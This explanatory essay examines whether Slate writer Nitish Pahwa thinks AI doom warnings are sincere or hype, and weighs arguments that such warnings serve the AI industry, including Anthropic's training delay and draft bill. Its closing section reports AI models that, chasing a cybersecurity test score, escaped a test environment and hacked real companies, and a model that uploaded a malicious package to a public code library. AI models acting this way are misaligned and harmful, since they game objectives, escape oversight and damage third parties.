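# Nitish Pahwa on AI existential risk, doomerism and industry hype

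## Who is Nitish Pahwa, and what is the dispute over AI doom?

Nitish Pahwa is a staff writer at the American online magazine Slate, where he covers business and technology, including the companies that build artificial intelligence. Since 2023, some of the people who run those companies have warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Journalists disagree about whether these warnings are honest alarm from people who know the technology well or an unusual sort of sales pitch. Working out where one reporter stands takes some care, because people on every side use the same few words to mean different things.

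### Pahwa at Slate

Pahwa has been a guest several times on *What Next: TBD*, the technology edition of Slate's podcast *What Next*, which Lizzie O'Leary hosts. On 5 April 2024, he discussed Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had just gone public, and Slate billed him as "associate writer on business and tech". In November 2024, for an episode about people leaving X, he was "Slate business writer". By 24 January 2025, when he discussed the technology executives in prominent seats at Trump's second inauguration, Slate listed him as a staff writer. It is unclear whether "business writer" was a position between the other two or a producer's shorthand.

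The title has stayed put since then. He was a staff writer in March 2025, when Slate brought him on for an episode in which the show made its own memecoin, a kind of cryptocurrency with no intrinsic value. He was one at the end of that year too, in the feed that also carries Slate's *Will A.I. Take My Job?*, and again in June 2026, when he discussed his piece on smart TVs on Slate's podcast ICYMI. (The episode description, as it appears in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about slate plus*, misspells his surname.)

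Only one of those six episodes, the year-end one, was mainly about AI. The others covered social networks, cryptocurrency, television and billionaires in politics. Pahwa is a business reporter who covers AI as one industry among several, so he will probably ask who profits from a claim sooner than a science reporter would. This is a guess about how he works and doesn't indicate what he concludes.

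### The vocabulary

In this dispute, existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out because of AI or permanently loses control of its own future. The definition includes a future in which nobody is killed but humans live under machines they cannot overrule. In the usual scenario, developers build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything (a "superintelligence"), its goals turn out to differ from theirs, and by the time they notice, they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The system needn't be malicious; believers point out that humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, mostly without meaning to.

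Worry about AI existential risk predates ChatGPT. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces it to at least 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and AI researchers including Max Tegmark raised it.

A doomer is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause such a catastrophe. The name is informal and often mocking, and writers use it loosely. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* applies it to thinkers who believe that AI *could* destroy humanity, which is a much weaker claim. It places several of them on the OpenAI board during the boardroom fight of late 2023, when Sam Altman briefly lost his job as chief executive. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty and someone who thinks it nearly certain may both be called doomers. This is why people ask each other for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI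 doomsday. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), the question became almost common inside Silicon Valley and even outside it.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with their money and careers. Quillette's critical essay *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) starts its history of the movement with two small nonprofits in Oxford. Giving What We Can, which started in 2009, helped people pick effective charities and pledge a share of their income. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, followed in 2011. Part of the movement came to think that preventing human extinction did more good than almost anything else, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Effective altruists then put money and people into AI safety. They found a loyal audience in Silicon Valley, including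 many of OpenAI's early safety staff.

The two labels only partly overlap. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animal welfare. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, came to fear AI after a career in research. He left a senior job at Google in May 2023 so he could speak more freely about his fears.

Hype, finally, means claims about AI's power or prospects that go beyond the evidence and help the people who sell or fund it. David Karpf (2024), writing about Altman, calls the optimistic kind "textbook Silicon Valley mythmaking", in which the breakthrough is always close, the hard problems are basically solved, and investors should spend billions now to make trillions later. Karpf finds the same story in the dot-com boom of the 1990s, in nanotechnology in the 2000s, and in cryptocurrency and robotics in the 2010s. On his account, the technologies never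 quite arrive as promised, but the stories keep regulators and ordinary people from getting involved.

People disagree about whether a *warning* can also be hype. Someone who says that AI will cure every disease and someone who says that it will kill everyone agree that AI is, or soon will be, enormously powerful. A company that wants investors to believe that could find either claim useful.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

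Two public documents from spring 2023 brought the argument to people outside specialist circles. Commentators often conflate them, though they differ a good deal.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published the pause letter in March. Its signers asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Their argument included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Elon Musk signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton. In *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says more than 30,000 "experts" signed, but members of the public could also sign.

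The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, followed with the extinction statement in May. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 scientists and executives signed at the time, according to *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, a press article from late 2023. Bill Gates and the musician Grimes signed, but the statement made news because the heads of three of the most important AI companies in the world did too: Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

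The pause letter's demand specified a threshold and a duration, so anyone could check whether a laboratory had complied, and none of the leading ones stopped. The extinction statement made no demand, so Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could sign it and go on training models without contradicting it. A suspicious reader will therefore give their signatures little weight. A friendlier reader will answer that the statement was meant to get hundreds of people with different remedies in mind on the record, and that a single bare sentence was the only text they could all have agreed on. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended it along those lines in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, saying that many people held such concerns in private.

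A journalist can scoff at the extinction statement without scoffing at the pause letter, and vice versa. Someone might think a pause is unworkable but the fear behind it reasonable, or favour a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs or misinformation.

Public attention then moved on, at least for a while, though not as completely as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy suggested in March 2026. It wrote that people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world", while a few, such as the researcher Nate Soares, kept at it. But in 2025 the signers of another open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Improve the News' *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban* reported. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, according to a criminal complaint,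 and Altman asked the public to lower the temperature on AI. In *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Platformer's columnist asked who had turned it up in the first place, a pointed question because Altman had signed the extinction statement. The news about AI changed after 2023, which bears on whether a reporter covering it changed his view.

### Sincere, self-serving, or useful to others

One can take the warnings at face value, as coming from frightened people who want governments and colleagues to act. Hinton's resignation is good evidence for this in his case, since he gave something up. Company heads are harder to explain, because people who fear a technology would not normally hurry to build it. The NonZero Newsletter finds an explanation in a blog post that Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Altman argued that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed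 up the good guys", because a great deal would depend on the first superhuman machine intelligence. Anyone who believes that and counts himself among the good guys has reason both to be afraid and to race. This shows that the two attitudes are compatible, but not that Altman holds both. The argument is also a very convenient one for the head of an AI company to believe.

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, takes the opposite view. "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm," Baker told Popular Science about the extinction statement. Baker argues that talk of hypothetical catastrophe distracts the public and regulators from the harm AI does now, including exploited labour, stolen data and the climate impact of running the systems. Other critics focus on the industry's calls for regulation.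 Altman told Congress in May 2023 that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and asked for specific rules. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* notes that newcomers have ample opportunity to upset the leaders in such a fast-moving market, and suggests that this may strengthen the push for stricter rules. Such rules could favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that start-ups can't.

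Another, mixed reading is that people who sincerely fear AI are useful to commercial interests that do not share their fears. For example, a lobbyist might quote a researcher who means what he says. Alex Kantrowitz argues for a version of this reading in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, a Big Technology article that Slate republished.

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three questions as one: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether it is true. A roofer who says your roof will leak next winter may well believe it, will earn money if you believe it too, and might be right. You would have to check each of these separately, and you would have to inspect the roof to find out whether the roofer is right.

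Baker's remark runs two of the questions together. "Self-serving" is a claim about gain and "disguised" is a claim about belief, and evidence that OpenAI profits from fear of AI does little to show that Altman is faking his. Neither claim touches the truth of the warning. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, is more careful in *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*. He doubts that the danger is real, and compares the alarm to old panics about novels corrupting the young and elevators causing brain fever. But he adds that he holds some of the believers in high regard and feels obliged to make sure that he understands them. That is a "no" on truth and a "yes" on belief, with nothing said about gain. (Ng runs AI businesses of his own, so the question about gain applies to doubters as well.)

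By the definition above, hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence and benefits the people selling the product, whether or not the speaker believes it. So if Pahwa calls talk of doom hype, he is not necessarily calling anyone a liar, and he can grant that a doomer is sincere without conceding that the doomer is right.

### What would show Pahwa's own view

The best evidence of what Pahwa thinks is a judgment he states in his own voice, in an article or on a recording, for example, that a warning about AI is overblown, well founded, or good for business.

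The most common mistake in inferring a reporter's views is to treat a quotation as agreement. Reporters often quote people they disagree with, and a business writer who gives a critic of OpenAI three paragraphs may only be doing the job. A single quotation is very weak evidence of what a writer thinks, though a heavy tilt in whom they quote over many articles would mean something. Choice of subject is even weaker evidence, because editors assign stories and reporters have to respond to the news. A reporter who writes about data centres and layoffs but never about extinction may think extinction is a silly topic, or may have a colleague who covers it.

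Headlines are especially weak evidence of a writer's views, since editors often write them to attract readers. The same goes for podcast descriptions. The one for Pahwa's year-end episode, "2025: Dystopian Tech of the Year", opens with AI boosters who "spent the year wedging the tech into our lives". Pahwa may well share that opinion, but the show's staff normally write such descriptions. The line also concerns pushy products and has no bearing on human extinction.

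Evidence that Pahwa changed his view must also include two of his judgments on the same question, one from 2023 and one from later. Sceptical pieces about an open letter in 2023 and AI company finances in 2025 would show that the news had changed, but Pahwa could have held both opinions all along.

The views of Slate's other contributors and podcast guests are not evidence of Pahwa's own. The magazine has published several writers on AI doom, including Kantrowitz, and its podcasts feature outside guests on related subjects. In the same week as Pahwa's year-end episode, *What Next: TBD* re-aired an interview with Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer, about whether the AI bubble was bursting. A few weeks earlier, Josh Keating of Vox had appeared on the show to discuss AI and nuclear weapons.

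## What has Pahwa said about AI doom, safety advocacy and hype?

Searches found no statement of Pahwa's own view on whether AI could destroy humanity, though he may well have published one, since he covers the industry. They found a few articles and podcast appearances and one social media post, mostly about what AI companies are doing now. Pahwa's opinion is unclear for most of these.

### 2023 and 2024

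Nothing by Pahwa turned up on the pause letter, the extinction statement, effective altruism, the fight over Altman's job at OpenAI, or SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. An opinion piece by Pahwa on it would be especially useful, because it is hard to argue for or against such a law without some view of how likely the catastrophe is.

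The one confirmed Slate article by Pahwa from these years, published in February 2024, is about the decline of the question-and-answer site Quora and the AI-generated entries on it. Such entries are a present harm to information, because people go to these sites hoping that someone who knows the subject will reply, and machine-written answers make that less likely. People can worry about this whether or not they fear that AI will cause extinction.

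The article is still a sensible place to look for Pahwa's view of the OpenAI crisis, because Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, was one of the OpenAI directors who removed Altman.

### Energy and data centres

In October 2025 Pahwa posted on Bluesky about OpenAI's call for 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, roughly the capacity of the entire American nuclear fleet. The topic alone doesn't show whether he saw the figure as hype, feared for the climate and household bills, or simply considered it news.

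The same problem affects his podcast appearances. No remarks by Pahwa from the December 2025 episode on dystopian technology have turned up, only the show's description. In 2026 he also appeared on an episode about New York's data-centre moratorium. Data centres house the computers that train and run AI systems, so people might support a halt to building them because they fear extinction and want to slow AI, or only because they want to keep their electricity bills down. Even a clear statement from Pahwa in favour of a moratorium would not show his view of doom unless he also gave his reasons.

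### The pope's encyclical

The most promising item is a May 2026 Slate article on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI (a formal letter setting out Church teaching). Slate's summary of the article calls the encyclical "an urgent warning". Pahwa probably wrote the article, since an index page links it to his author newsletter, but that link isn't a byline, and an editor may have written the summary.

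Suppose that he did write it, and that he agrees with the pope. What would he be agreeing with?

Before he wrote the encyclical, Leo compared AI to the first industrial revolution and spoke of new challenges to "human dignity, justice, and labour", in remarks that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. In the book-length encyclical, according to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* (2026), Leo compares the rise of AI to the Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which God punishes humans for their pride, and worries about people whose jobs AI is replacing or is likely to replace.

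*Pope Leo's Unsettling Vision of the AI Future* gives a longer list of Leo's concerns. He worries about unemployment, particularly among the young, and about the environmental damage from infrastructure that uses so much energy. He condemns the exploitation of the people who label data for AI systems, screen disturbing content, or extract the raw materials for devices and chips. He also firmly opposes autonomous weapons because "Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation".

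New Lines Magazine reports Leo's view that AI cannot benefit everyone if only a small elite builds and controls it. In the Lawfare podcast *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley*, DiResta, Hale and Patja (2026) discussed whether to read the encyclical as opposing centralised power rather than technology.

None of these dangers requires a machine that escapes human control. Leo objects to autonomous weapons because they hand moral judgment to machines, so his objection would stand even if the weapons did exactly what their owners wanted. His worry about elites is closer to existential risk because it also involves losing control, but in this case most people lose it to a few other people. An AI company could make its systems perfectly obedient and still leave that problem unsolved, or make it worse.

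"Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed," Leo said when he presented the encyclical, adding that he had deliberately chosen so strong a word to get people's attention. His remarks on weapons and elites make it more natural to read this line, his most quoted, as a concern about the people holding the technology, though it does sound like something a doomer might say.

In *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider argues that a central aim of the encyclical is to counter the "secular apocalypses" that have spread in AI culture. If he is right, a writer who is tired of hearing about the end of the world could praise the encyclical for that reason. Other interpretations are possible, and a reader who already fears superintelligence could still find support in the story of Babel, but admiration for Leo is poor evidence of belief in AI doom.

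The words "urgent warning" are also weak evidence of Pahwa's own view, because a reporter could fairly describe the encyclical that way without agreeing with it. Leo welcomes what AI can do in medicine, research and education, as Michigan Public notes, and he calls it "a valuable tool". But *Pope Leo's Unsettling Vision of the AI Future* describes his alarm as detailed and his hope as "perfunctory and brief". Which of Leo's fears Pahwa shares, if any, is unknown.

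Leo presented the encyclical alongside Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement. A reporter who suspects that AI companies profit from talk about danger could easily criticize Olah's presence, while one who thinks Anthropic's fears are sincere might credit the company for coming to hear the criticism. Pahwa's reaction would therefore be a better test of his attitude to the industry, but no comment by him on Olah's presence has come to light.

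### The two periods compared

The searches found no judgment by Pahwa on doom arguments, open letters or effective altruism from 2023 through 2026, so his earlier and later views can't be compared. This includes the open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, which he could have written about in 2025 or 2026.

Company promises come up only in the later period, in the Bluesky post about OpenAI's 100 gigawatts. That post does not show whether Pahwa had believed such promises earlier.

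Present harms are the only topic that appears in both periods. In early 2024 Pahwa was writing about AI's effect on a website. By 2026 he was discussing data centres, and he had probably also written about an encyclical that deals with jobs, the environment and war. His subjects had broadened as the industry grew, but a business reporter would have had to cover that growth whatever he thought about extinction risk.

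## Does warning of AI catastrophe serve the AI industry?

Pahwa has given no known answer to this question, but many other writers have. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, University College Cork lecturer James O'Sullivan makes one of the fullest cases that the warnings serve the industry. He argues that the warnings make AI companies look powerful, steer lawmakers towards far-off dangers, and draw attention away from people AI is hurting now.

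### Danger as advertising

Warnings of superintelligence make AI companies' products sound powerful, and O'Sullivan thinks the companies use them to justify enormous valuations without steady profits. He writes that perhaps normal business metrics stop mattering if a firm is building "humanity's last invention", and he explains Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI this way. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* applies a similar argument to individuals. Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder then on trial for fraud, were prominent voices on the AI apocalypse, and a cynic might point out that this kept their names in the press.

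The argument is plausible, but O'Sullivan doesn't show that any investor reasoned this way. As he also mentions, Microsoft had a more ordinary motive for investing, since it uses OpenAI's models in its own products. And some people who sell AI dismiss talk of extinction, though they would have a reason to encourage it if it were such good advertising. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI start-up Cohere, called debating extinction "an absurd use of our time" in June 2023.

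Many of the people who warn of AI catastrophe have no AI to sell, and the worry is older than the AI companies. In O'Sullivan's own history of the idea, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had talked about a technological "singularity", in which machines would improve their own design. Irving John Good developed the idea in the 1960s, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide audience in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. The companies may still have taken up the fear because it was useful to them. O'Sullivan goes further and calls the distraction "neither accidental nor benign", which is a claim about intent, but most of his evidence is about who benefits.

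Alex Kantrowitz's argument doesn't depend on the claim about intent. In a 2023 article for Big Technology, he allows that doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but says that people with other intentions are exploiting them. Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong* describes him as having little patience for the doomers' views. His argument is harder to refute than O'Sullivan's because showing that a doomer is sincere doesn't count against it, though it doesn't settle whether the doomer is right.

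### Rules and attention

Critics also suspect that big companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. O'Sullivan's examples of regulation don't fit this suspicion well. He notes that US Executive Order 14110 placed its strongest duties on developers of models trained above certain thresholds of computing power. Such thresholds burden the largest developers and exempt start-ups that can't afford that much computing.

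Some of the critics' claims are also in tension with each other. O'Sullivan says the companies' role as guardians of humanity requires "minimal regulation", while others accuse the same companies of asking for too much of it. Either could be true of a given company at a given time. But if seeking rules and avoiding them both count as proof of self-interest, nothing a company does could count against the theory.

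The accusation came up again in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics quickly alleged regulatory capture and virtue signalling, and objected that the industry could in theory stop the work itself. The signers had already written in the statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They proposed no specific rule that would favour anyone, though a sceptic could reply that an agreed pace would help today's leaders stay ahead.

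O'Sullivan is most persuasive on present harms. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and content moderators, mainly in poorer countries, who view images of child abuse for low pay so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He argues that any time spent on hypothetical machines is taken away from these people.

That assumes a fixed supply of attention, which O'Sullivan doesn't try to measure. Alarm about extinction may take legislators' time away from warehouse workers, or it may have got some of them interested in AI in the first place. The executive order he criticizes also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination.

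### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories at MIT, sending 143 emails in total. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories.

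Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The contributors' worries included misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and damage to the environment. O'Sullivan says the doom debate pushes aside much the same concerns.

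This was a course paper without peer review, and only about a quarter of the emails produced a contribution. Those who replied were describing their own motives, and they may have been unusually keen to distance themselves from the letter's more dramatic passages. Still, the paper is good evidence that signing the pause letter did not make someone a doomer.

At a conference in Paris on 16 June 2023, Musk said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," and added that he had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one. The remark is weak evidence of bad faith. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, doubted that anybody who signed had expected a pause. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk also repeated his warning of a possible catastrophe and his call for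 strong regulation at the event. The better reason to suspect Musk is that he has founded AI companies of his own, and a pause at OpenAI would have given them time to catch up.

Hinton, for all his alarm, thought the pause made no sense, because the research would go on in China.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Signers give up very little by signing a letter, so a company's actions are more useful evidence. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend, and to guard its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very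 substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of the 42-day delay. Eli Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this a slight underestimate. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime.

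Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland gives this more credit. His group's model predicts that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI took over more of AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same model, so this is not independent confirmation. They point out that Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two". By their estimate, even the 60-day wait that he wants lawmakers to consider would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

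One would expect Amodei to make real sacrifices if he is sincerely afraid, and to make gestures that look good but require little of him if he is selling something.

Anthropic made some real sacrifices. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. But the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's record $81 billion stock market debut, and the shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Critics could cite this as a clear example of a safety warning benefiting an AI company. However, insiders had spent the weekend sharing rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption,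 which could also have excited investors. Even if the announcement did lift the shares, the decision could still have been sincere.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, someone would blow the whistle if the company were only using it as cover to keep racing.

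The small effect does not show that Amodei is insincere. He thinks that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Someone who believes this and is badly frightened might offer the same six weeks as someone who only wants good publicity. But the numbers do show that the delay gave the public very little extra time, whatever Anthropic gave up for it.

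Some of the harshest reactions came from people who fear AI more than Amodei does. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. The theory that doom talk is advertising for the industry does not easily explain critics like Häggström, who say the company should stop.

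### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's lobbying is a better test than the delay, because a law would still bind the company after the publicity had faded. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft that would have let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. AI companies could have paid the independent evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The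 draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates considered Anthropic’s draft bill worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that evaluators would need no licence and so would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft would arguably make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were, and that it read as though business interests had won out over safety.

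Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company would like to see in law. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that when a company circulates a bill, it is telling lawmakers what it is asking for. In December, Amodei conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that the clause overriding state laws was too broad, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He denied that the company had given up on stricter rules and said that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard.

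This is the best evidence here for the critics' suspicion about rules, because a company that warns of catastrophe circulated a draft that would have made it hard for the government to stop one of its models. It fits the rest of their case less well. The draft left state child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, so Anthropic was not using distant dangers to remove protections against present ones. The loudest objections came from the doomers who take the distant dangers most seriously, the very people Kantrowitz's argument would suggest Anthropic was exploiting.

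### What AI systems did in 2026

Whether a warning counts as hype depends on the evidence for it, and by the end of 2026 there was much more evidence. That summer, AI models trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test autonomously broke out of a test environment and hacked real companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

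There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup.

People can no longer dismiss as sales talk the claims that AI can carry out serious cyberattacks or that it is accelerating AI research. O'Sullivan complains that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, was set up around "extreme, hypothetical risks", but autonomous hacking, at least, is no longer hypothetical.

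Extinction would require much more, above all an AI system that people could no longer correct or switch off. In the Hugging Face breach, the models were pursuing a test score, people found out, and OpenAI was able to pause its training. The breach resembles the doomers' scenario in one respect, because the models pursued their target in a way nobody had wanted. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown. The 2026 incidents are compatible with either view.
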